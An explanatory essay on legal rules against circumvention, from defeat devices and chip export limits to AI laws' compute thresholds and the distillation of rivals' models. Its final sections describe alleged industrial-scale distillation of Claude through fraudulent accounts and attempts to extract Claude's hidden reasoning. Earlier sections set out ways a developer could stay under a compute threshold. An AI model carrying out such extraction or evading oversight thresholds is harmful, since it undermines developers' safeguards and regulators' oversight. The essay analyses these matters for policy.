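The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security, under section 721 of the Defense Production Act. Its regulations used to contain a clause, 31 CFR 800.104 (*Transactions or devices for avoidance*), that was almost the same as the one in the merger rules. In the clause's example, a foreign company sends money to a US citizen, who buys an American business on its behalf under an informal arrangement. The committee may review the purchase even though the buyer on paper is American, because the real buyer is the foreign company.

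The Treasury rewrote these regulations in 2020, and *31 CFR Part 800* now uses that section number for a rule about dates. The principle survives in statute, which carries more authority than a regulation. In 2018 Congress extended the committee's jurisdiction to any transaction with a structure designed or intended to evade section 721. It is hard to judge how well either version has worked, because the committee reviews transactions in confidence.

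### Volkswagen and the test

US law forbids defeat devices, which are parts or software that weaken a car's emission controls in conditions that drivers normally meet. The law allows some exceptions, such as devices that protect the engine from damage. The definition depends on how the controls work on the road, so a manufacturer cannot defend a device by showing that the car passes the official test.

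From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the emissions test from details such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. In a narrow sense the cars met the limit, because they produced the required figures in the laboratory. But regulators wanted those figures only as evidence of how the cars behaved on the road, and the software made that evidence false. Volkswagen also hid the software when it applied for approval, and misled officials who later asked why emissions were higher on the road. In tax terms this was evasion, because it involved deception. The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8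 billion.

European courts dealt with a case closer to avoidance. EU law bans devices that weaken a car's emission controls, with an exception for protecting the engine. Manufacturers relied on that exception for some diesel cars whose controls worked fully only in mild weather. In 2022 the European Court of Justice considered Volkswagen cars whose controls worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. It held that the exception cannot cover a device that has to operate for most of the year, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

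The American ban was decades old when Volkswagen broke it. The company had paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle a complaint about undisclosed devices in earlier models. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the diesel software by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment, rather than in a laboratory, and published their results in 2014. Since 2017 the EU has required new models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test, and roadside measurements have found much lower emissions from newer diesels.

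### Split platforms and travelling bicycles

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other conditions, its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids a company to split a service, by contract, technology or any other means, to get below these thresholds. If a marketplace with 60 million users divides itself into two apps with 30 million each for this purpose, the European Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper.

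Article 13 also applies after designation. A gatekeeper may not undermine its duties through contract terms, technical choices or interface design. For example, if it has to let users switch to a rival, it may not hide the option deep in its menus. In April 2025 the Commission issued its first fines under the Act, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Both fines were for breaching particular duties, so they are weak evidence about what Article 13 adds.

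Anti-dumping law has a much longer record. Governments put extra duties on goods that foreign producers sell abroad at unfairly low prices. A duty usually names a product and a country, so a producer can escape it by sending parts to another country for assembly. EU law lets the Commission extend the duty if a practice with no sufficient economic justification apart from the duty has changed the pattern of trade and undermines the duty's effect. These conditions resemble the tests of purpose and substance in tax law, but officials start from trade figures rather than one company's plan. Assembly counts as circumvention only if parts from the original country make up at least 60% of the value of all the parts, and it is exempt if it adds more than 25% of the manufacturing cost.

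The EU has applied anti-circumvention rules to bicycles for decades. It imposed a 30.6% duty on Chinese bicycles in 1993 and extended it to important bicycle parts in 1997. It extended the duty, by then 48.5%, to bicycles from Indonesia, Malaysia, Sri Lanka and Tunisia in 2013 and from Cambodia, Pakistan and the Philippines in 2015. It exempted factories that could prove they were not circumventing the duty. The EU was able to show circumvention each time, but it had to show it again whenever the trade moved.

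### Chips that fit under the limit

AI chips are the best-documented recent case of designs that stay just below a numerical limit. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The main limit applied only to chips that met two conditions. A chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked with, had to reach 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

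Nvidia's A100 performed 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 624 by 8 gives 4,992. It exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia later made the H800, a similar version of its much faster H100.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition about exchanging data and controlled any chip with a total processing performance (TPP), its new name for the first measure, of 4,800 or more. To catch slightly weaker chips too, it added a measure of density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The controls also covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP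 of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, for a density of 2.9. Its TPP was 32 below the minimum for the first combination, and its density was below the minimum for the second.

| Chip | TPP | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Above | Above |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Below | Above |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Below | Above |
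| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Below |

Nvidia correctly said that the A800 met the government's "clear test". The export regulations already had a general clause forbidding anyone to act with intent to evade them, but it was no use here because a chip below the limits did not need a licence. The merger clause is likewise no use against a deal priced below the threshold.

Whether the redesigns defeated the rule's purpose depends on the chip. The A800 and H800 kept all the computing power but communicated with other chips more slowly, which skilled engineers could partly make up for. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H20 is a harder case. It had less than a sixth of the H100's computing power, so it was much weaker for training, as the bureau had wanted. But it had more and faster memory than the H100, which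 made it very good at running models that were already trained. It complied in substance if the rule was meant only to restrict training, but much less so if the government also wanted to restrict the running of advanced models.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, because of how fast the chip could move data. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. Three months later the government said it would grant the licences after all, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. By then it was hard to tell what purpose a court should have read into the limits.

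### Renting what nobody may ship

A Chinese company could rent chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, even when sending those chips to China required a licence. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 opinion from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that treated computing capacity supplied over a network as outside the export rules. The bureau reaffirmed the opinion in 2014.

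The bureau narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. Its press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's purpose as preventing circumvention of existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The rule itself, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows they are for a data centre that will give significant computing power to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It does not declare that renting is itself exporting. A company can fall within the rule because of where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot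 avoid the rule by using a subsidiary in Singapore.

"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 would come to about 32 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, describes the rule's safeguards against evasion of its threshold. The rule adds together the TPP of data centres that a network links into a unified whole. It also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, whether or not the current holder of the chips took part in the original sale.

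But the link has to be between the data centres. A customer that rents smaller amounts from unconnected operators may stay below the threshold with each of them, and no operator sees the total, much like the three banks with $9,000 each. The note suggests that operators consider separating the computing they sell to the affected customers from the rest. It also calls the rule's position on the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators who relied on two official opinions have a strong claim to fair warning, much stronger than Liberty Global's. Operators already serving the affected customers have ninety days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

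Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. This exemption depends on what the chips are used for, which is harder for an outsider to check than the number of chips.

The bureau took a blunter approach to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exports of advanced chips to these countries now need a licence because of a higher risk that someone will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The licence requirement leaves less room for intermediaries but burdens many buyers who never intended to evade the rules. It is too early to know whether either part of the rule works.

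### Owned by a listed company

The bureau also keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Until September 2025, a listing did not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries, so a separate company with the same owner could often keep buying. The bureau then extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by companies on certain lists. It adds their stakes together, so the restrictions apply if one listed company owns 30% of a business and another owns 25%. They do not apply at 30% and 19%, although the exporter should treat such large holdings as a warning sign.

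This affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before the bureau suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, during a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. China in turn kept its measures against 11 American entities suspended for two more months, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026).

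The rule was not in force in early December 2026. It will apply again after 10 January unless the bureau acts. Neither notice from November suggests that the rule was badly drafted or that the gap had closed. The two governments were bargaining, and a clause against evasion was something they could trade.

### Patching or a general clause

Patching a rule gives fair warning. Everyone could read the 2023 chip limits, and nobody paid a penalty for having sold an A800 while it was legal. But patching is slow. The bureau took about a year to restrict the A800, and the H20 was on sale for more than a year before the letter of April 2025. Congress can often make up for a slow tax fix by raising the money elsewhere, but buyers can keep using chips delivered before the rule changed.

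A general clause should avoid delay because it applies from the first day. It works well when someone hides or divides a thing that the rule already covers, as with the hardware stores or the foreign buyer's American friend. It does little when the rule measures the wrong thing, because the A800 is below the limit in substance as well as in form. In that case, a quick way to change the measure works better. The bureau's letter to Nvidia did this by naming the chip and applying only to future sales. But officials can also abandon such a letter quickly, as they did within three months for the H20.

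The evidence of success is strongest for vehicle emissions, mainly because of road testing. The ban on defeat devices alone had failed to stop Volkswagen for years. The merger clause has produced settlements against fairly obvious schemes. HSF Kramer calls enforcement sporadic, which could mean that the clause deters most companies or that the agencies miss most cases. Trade officials have repeatedly won cases, but bicycles kept arriving from other countries.

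The first chip controls failed to keep chips suitable for advanced training out of China. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. He had an interest in making his engineers' work look difficult, but little reason to invent a shortage. The controls seem to have made advanced AI harder to develop in China, even though Nvidia designed around one of the limits in about a month.

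## Judging a developer that stays below an AI law's threshold

Laws on advanced AI use numerical thresholds, much as the chip controls did. The thresholds are based on the number of operations in a model's training because nobody can measure the model's danger before training begins. A developer below the threshold has lighter duties or none. Whether staying below the threshold is evasion depends on what the law counts and how the developer kept the count low.

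### What each law counts

*What Are Frontier AI Models*, a guide to these laws from the think tank Third Way, explains that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. According to Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, the count covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before release. Its examples are pre-training (the first and usually largest stage), fine-tuning, and generating synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model).

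California's AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the law's definitions, which count operations from "the original training run", later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases such a model and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

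From January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply the same two figures. New York and California require identical plans and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from July 2026, uses nearly the same definition of a frontier model. It measures the size of a developer and its affiliates over 36 months, so a group would gain less by shifting income from one year to the next. But its safety plan and audit duties apply only to a group with both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development. Those duties would not apply to a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing, even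 if it had done nothing to avoid them.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Size test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25, as a presumption | None |
| California, SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in a year, with affiliates |
| New York, RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | 10^26 | Same as California |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months, with affiliates |

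### Wording against evasion in the EU

None of these definitions contains anything like the American merger clause, which requires officials to disregard a device for avoiding the duty. Recital 22 of the EU Act does give "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation" as a reason for applying the Act to foreign providers and users of AI systems if they intend the output for use in the EU. An example is a company abroad that runs an AI system there to score loan applicants for a bank in Frankfurt. A recital can guide a court's reading of the articles, but it imposes no duty itself. Recital 22 also concerns where a system runs, so it gives little help with a developer that keeps its count below the threshold.

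The Act's better protection is that the 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption. The European Commission can designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, after considering factors such as test results and the number of users. A provider above the figure can argue that its model does not carry the risk. A developer that stops at 9×10^24 with a model as good as the market leaders' therefore gains little. The drawback is that smaller developers cannot be sure of their position from the compute count alone.

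Yew and colleagues sort possible routes around the Act into three tiers, by how much of the Act still applies to the company. In the first tier, the company escapes the Act's scope. It might place a human reviewer between an AI system and the final decision, then argue that the product no longer acts with any autonomy. Yew and colleagues warn that the reviewer may not reduce the risk, because people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice. In the second tier, the company claims an exemption, such as the one for open-source models. In the third, it moves into a category with lighter duties, as Chrysler did when it designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck.

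Staying below 10^25 belongs in the third tier, because the provider of a smaller general-purpose model must still keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Under SB 53 the same conduct belongs in the first tier, because the law puts no safety duties on a developer that has never trained a model above 10^26. An American developer therefore has more to gain from a low compute count.

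The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a rough test for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. It does so if the modification takes more than a third of the operations that went into the original. This spares the many businesses that lightly adapt a model for their own use. However, the more operations the original took, the more a company can use without becoming a provider. If the original took 3×10^26 operations, a company could use 9×10^25 to modify it, nine times the Act's threshold, and still be below a third. The guidelines describe the test as indicative, so the Commission could depart from it in such a case.

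### Affiliates and corporate form

SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own, so a company cannot escape the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. It does not add affiliates' computing power in the same way. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. Including intent helps the law cover a developer that plans to pass the threshold but has not yet done so.

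The state law does less about two companies that share the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and its sister company continues with another 9×10^25. The model is a frontier model because the definition adds later training to the original run. But if the companies count as separate persons, neither is a frontier developer, because neither has used 10^26 operations itself. A court could probably close this gap by the reasoning in *Court Holding*, which treated a sale signed by the Millers as a sale by their company. It is easy to treat the steps as a single project when the two companies have the same owner, budget and training plan. The federal bill leaves out the words about what the person itself has used, so it might cover both companies without this reasoning.

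The bill has a different flaw in its definition of an affiliate, which covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled that way, or shares a common controller that way. Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly, which is the simplest form of control. Probably nobody intended that. The judges in *Hurstwood* might have read the words in light of their purpose, but a judge who shared Eid's view of drafting errors might not. Congress could fix this now by adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary".

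All these tests depend on control, so an investor that funds a laboratory and takes a minority stake falls outside them. Matco's contract with Deans Knight shows how much influence an investor can gain without meeting a formal test of control.

California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable. A court would first have had to find that the companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and that this structure would frustrate an injunction or the recovery of penalties or damages. The second condition would have protected ordinary groups of companies, which often use subsidiaries to limit their risk.

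This clause determined who would pay for a violation, so it would have helped if a developer had put a dangerous model into a company with no assets. It would not have turned a model below the threshold into a covered one, so if a developer had kept every model below the threshold, there would have been no violation for the parent company to answer for.

### The distillation clause that New York removed

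The RAISE Act originally addressed distillation, which is one way to make a strong model with few training operations. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* explains that the text Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The second covered models distilled from a frontier model, however few operations their own training took.

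Hochul had signed on condition that lawmakers amend the Act. The amendment of 27 March 2026 replaced the distillation clause and the cost test with California's definition. It also dropped the annual outside audit and a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

When a legislature deletes words from a law, American courts usually assume it meant to give up what those words covered. A developer in New York therefore has a strong argument that the Act no longer covers distilled models below 10^26. The attorney general could reply that lawmakers replaced the whole definition to match California's and may never have made a separate decision about distillation. That reply is plausible, but a court would be bold to restore a clause that the legislature removed nine months before the Act took effect.

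The old clause also had a weakness, because training a small model with a powerful one does not make the small model dangerous. Companies train small models this way for tasks such as transcribing speech or sorting email. The original Act limited the problem by putting its duties only on developers whose computing costs exceeded $5 million for one frontier model and $100 million overall.

### A teacher and its student

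Suppose a company trains a model with 3×10^26 operations and uses it as the teacher for a second model, the student. The student's own training takes 4×10^25 operations, and the student performs almost as well as the teacher. The company keeps the teacher for internal use and sells access to the student.

The student's own training exceeds 10^25 operations, so the EU Act's presumption applies regardless of the teacher. The teacher could matter for a smaller student, because Recital 111 lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count toward the total. It does not list training the model that generates the data. To write a token, which is a word or part of a word, a model needs roughly two operations for each parameter (adjustable number) it uses. A teacher that uses 500 billion parameters for each token would therefore need about 10^24 operations to write a trillion tokens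 of training material. If the student's training took 9.5×10^24 operations, the total would be 1.05×10^25, which is above the threshold.

The student falls below the 10^26 threshold in California, the amended RAISE Act and the federal bill, at least on a straightforward reading. The company is still a frontier developer because it trained the teacher. If it is large enough, it must have a safety plan that covers the teacher and give the state summaries of the risks from using the teacher internally. But it does not have to publish a report on the student, which is the model customers use.

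The developer's duties under SB 53 depend on who owns the teacher. If another company owns it and sells its outputs to the student's developer for training, that developer has no duties because it has trained nothing above 10^26 operations, although its product is almost as capable as the teacher. The original RAISE Act would have treated the student as a frontier model whoever owned the teacher, but its spending tests might still have exempted the developer. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at about 40% of its peak speed, 4×10^25 operations cost roughly $56 million. A developer with no other frontier model would have exceeded the $5 million threshold but not the $100 million one.

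Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting everything a developer spends on a project, including preparing data, abandoned versions of the model, and training a teacher model for distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, had recommended counting only the complete training run, without discarded branches. Casper and colleagues think this narrower count would encourage developers to move computation into whatever activities the rule exempts.

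Their example is DeepSeek's V3, whose reported direct cost of less than $6 million did not include the cost of training R1, a stronger model used as one of its teachers. The example fairly shows how much a count can leave out, but DeepSeek built the published version of R1 on V3's base model, so a regulator that added up the two projects would have to avoid counting that base model twice.

When one company owns both models, the wider count gives 3.4×10^26 operations for the student, well above the American threshold. Casper and colleagues treat separate companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so the total is the same. For an ordinary customer, they count what the customer buys. The most natural reading is that this includes the 10^24 operations that produced the answers but not the training run behind them, which makes the total about 4.1×10^25.

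| Rule | Same company owns the teacher | Another company sells the teacher's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Student covered | Student covered |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act bill | Student probably outside; company covered because of the teacher | Student and its developer probably outside |
| Original RAISE Act | Student covered | Student covered, but its developer only if it had spent enough |
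| Wider count with a threshold of 10^26 | Student covered | Covered if the companies are formal partners, otherwise outside |

Casper and colleagues also exempt models and data that anyone can download for free, because it is often impossible to trace how many operations went into them and because everyone else can use them too. A developer could exploit that exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then completing it, so they suggest counting anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months.

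The wider count has the same weakness as New York's deleted clause. It would assign all 3×10^26 of a teacher's operations to a tiny student model that only transcribes speech. Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may want to regulate developers or families of models instead of single models, but leave the details to others. A regulator could also use the wider count only to decide which models to examine, and then impose duties based on what each model can do.

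### Could a Californian court count the teacher?

SB 53's wording leaves a judge some discretion. Its list of what the count "shall include" need not be complete, since lawyers often read "include" as introducing examples. A judge might count the teacher's training run toward the computing power used to train the student. The company must also publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, and a judge might apply that requirement to the student if the company sells it as a compact version of the teacher.

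Whether the definition adds the two runs together depends on how the company made the student. Some developers start with a copy of the teacher, remove parts of it and retrain the rest on the full teacher's outputs. That student is a modified form of the earlier model, so the definition already combines the two runs, for a total of 3.4×10^26. Other developers train a new network from scratch using the teacher's outputs. It is a stretch to say that they have modified the teacher, because the teacher is unchanged.

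The legislature's stated purpose does not help the state much. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) includes a finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Lawmakers thus knew that a dangerous model might fall outside the Act and expected to deal with it later. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) also shows that lawmakers removed the bill's coverage of models below the compute threshold during its passage.

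The instructions for reviewing the law's definitions support the same conclusion. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute count that includes another company's teacher model does poorly on all three. A developer also has a good claim to fair warning, because California has no equivalent of section 7701(o) of the tax code for its AI law and a violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

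A court would therefore probably leave a student model trained from scratch outside SB 53, even if the developer chose distillation to avoid the report. This is the better reading of the Act as it stands. The state's strongest case is against a company that modified a copy of its own teacher model or divided one training run between related companies, because the judge could apply the definition to what the developer did without adding to it.

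### What the developer gave up

The economic substance test asks what an arrangement changed apart from the tax bill. For a compute threshold, a similar question is whether the developer ended up with a weaker model. Consider three developers that each report 9×10^25 operations:

- The first planned a run of 2×10^26 and stopped early because it did not want the duties. Its model is noticeably weaker than the one it had planned.
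- The second moved most of the work into a teacher that it never released. Its model is about as strong as the one it had planned.
- The third found a better training method and never needed more operations. Its model is as strong as older ones that took three times as many.

The first developer had the most obvious motive to avoid the law, but it also has the best defence, because it changed the quantity that the threshold measures and its model lost capability as a result. It is like the parties to a merger who agree a genuine price just below the reporting threshold. The second developer comes closest to evasion, because it kept the capability and changed only where the operations appear in its accounts. A judge should still ask whether it would have made the student model without the threshold. If the student went on sale beside its teacher at a tenth of the price, that would be enough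 to explain why the developer made it. A withheld teacher, a training plan that repeatedly mentions the threshold, and a count of 9.9×10^25 operations would together be much stronger evidence of evasion.

The third developer has evaded nothing, although its model may be just as dangerous as the second developer's.

### When progress overtakes the threshold

By late 2026 the third case was common at one leading developer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts.

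On these figures, most new models from Anthropic, a leading company, were not frontier models under the law. The law would still impose some duties on Anthropic if any of its models passed the threshold, and "most" suggests that some did. Anthropic also publishes long safety reports with its models whether or not a statute requires them. But a less careful company could release equally capable models in California without publishing any safety reports.

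Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Anthropic kept its operation counts low because of the law. Kaplan attributes the growth in capabilities mainly to better algorithms, and a company short of chips has good reason to use fewer operations anyway. If we ask, as merger officials do, whether the company would have done the same without the duty, the answer is almost certainly yes.

Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. An official who relied on them could have accused Anthropic of hiding operations it never used. The report that SB 53 requires on a new model covers matters such as its release date and intended uses, but not the number of operations used to train it, and a developer that thinks it is below the threshold does not file a report. Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised account that auditors can check, with reasons for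 every estimate and exemption. If developers just below a threshold also had to file this account, a regulator could tell the second developer from the third.

The laws differ in how quickly anyone can change an outdated threshold. In the EU, the Commission can amend the figure to reflect better algorithms and hardware. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, but can only make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

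The federal bill would let an official raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the provision, which tells the official to choose the level that best covers dangerous models and to account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of danger each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. An earlier draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared with the state laws, would have required annual recommendations on whether to update the key definitions.

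Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would also have drawbacks. It would cover more developers whose models are well behind the leaders, and further progress would soon make the new figure outdated as well. Kaplan's article discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which was proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, so the third developer could not avoid a threshold based on loss merely by being efficient. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a developer could avoid the threshold by leaving more of the model's improvement to that stage.

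California may make the threshold matter less. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, along with independent testing during training and after release. A developer could not avoid such standards by staying below the threshold, but they would also burden the small companies that the 10^26 threshold was meant to spare.

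## Judging the distillation of another company's model

A developer may freely distil its own models, but a rival's terms of service usually forbid distilling the rival's models. A judge has to ask whether a developer that ignored those terms did more than breach a contract. Governments took up the question in 2026, after American companies accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models on a huge scale.

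### What the companies and agencies reported

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company had counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and a reply, in which three Chinese laboratories used its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. They concentrated on Claude's most distinctive skills, such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic noticed. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to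 it within 24 hours.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum called NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, he promised to share information with American AI companies, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The memorandum imposed no penalties. A response from China's Fudan University treats it as an escalation of American technology controls.

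In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the original three, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They also alleged that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A White House official had made the same accusation in July (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026).

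The advisory matters because the earlier accusations had come mostly from companies that compete with the accused. But it gives little evidence for its conclusions, and some details cannot be right as written. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5. A later version of V3 might explain part of the list. The mistake doesn't disprove the campaigns, which several companies detected separately, but a prosecutor would need better evidence.

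### Copyright, trade secrets and contract

Even if the reports are broadly accurate, most of the laws that might apply fit badly, according to the review in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

Copyright could protect a model's code, but the code stays on the owner's computers. The answers a distiller collects are mostly not protected, because American copyright requires a human author. Sokhansanj thinks Congress should leave it that way, since a right in a model's answers would let AI companies control how people use text that the companies did not write. Patents do not help much, because training on a model's answers does not by itself copy a patented method.

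A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training produces, are a good example, but distillers see only the model's answers, which any customer could get. American law also treats reverse engineering, or studying a product to find out how it works, as a proper way to learn a secret.

The model owner's best precedent is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, in which the Eleventh Circuit allowed a trade secret claim over the mass scraping of life insurance quotes from a website. Sokhansanj writes that the defendant allegedly gathered enough of a private database to threaten the business that owned it. The case also involved allegations of copied software code. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the scraper was rebuilding an existing database piece by piece, whereas a model has no store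 of finished answers to rebuild.

Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. That now looks too confident. Anthropic had already reported in February that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and the September advisory lists reasoning extraction among the Chinese companies' tactics. Many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning because rivals could train on it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS that favours sanctions. Tricking a model into revealing what its owner has deliberately hidden is much closer to an ordinary trade secret case, but the owner would still have to prove that the hidden text came out. Some of what Anthropic described was a new explanation that Claude wrote on request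 for a finished answer, rather than the hidden reasoning itself.

A contract claim is simpler, because the customer used the answers to train a competing model and the owner's terms forbid that. But the terms bind only those who accepted them. If a laboratory buys answers from a reseller, only the reseller has broken its contract with the owner, unless it was acting for the laboratory. The owner also needs a defendant whom a court can reach. Sokhansanj adds that a breach of terms can't by itself make someone a thief, because the word "thief" would then have no limit.

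### When access becomes computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorization or who "exceed authorized access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the second phrase narrowly. As Sokhansanj explains, it covers people who enter a part of the system that was closed to them, but not people who have a bad reason for looking at something they were allowed to see. A customer who opens an account honestly therefore probably doesn't violate the Act by later training a forbidden model on the answers.

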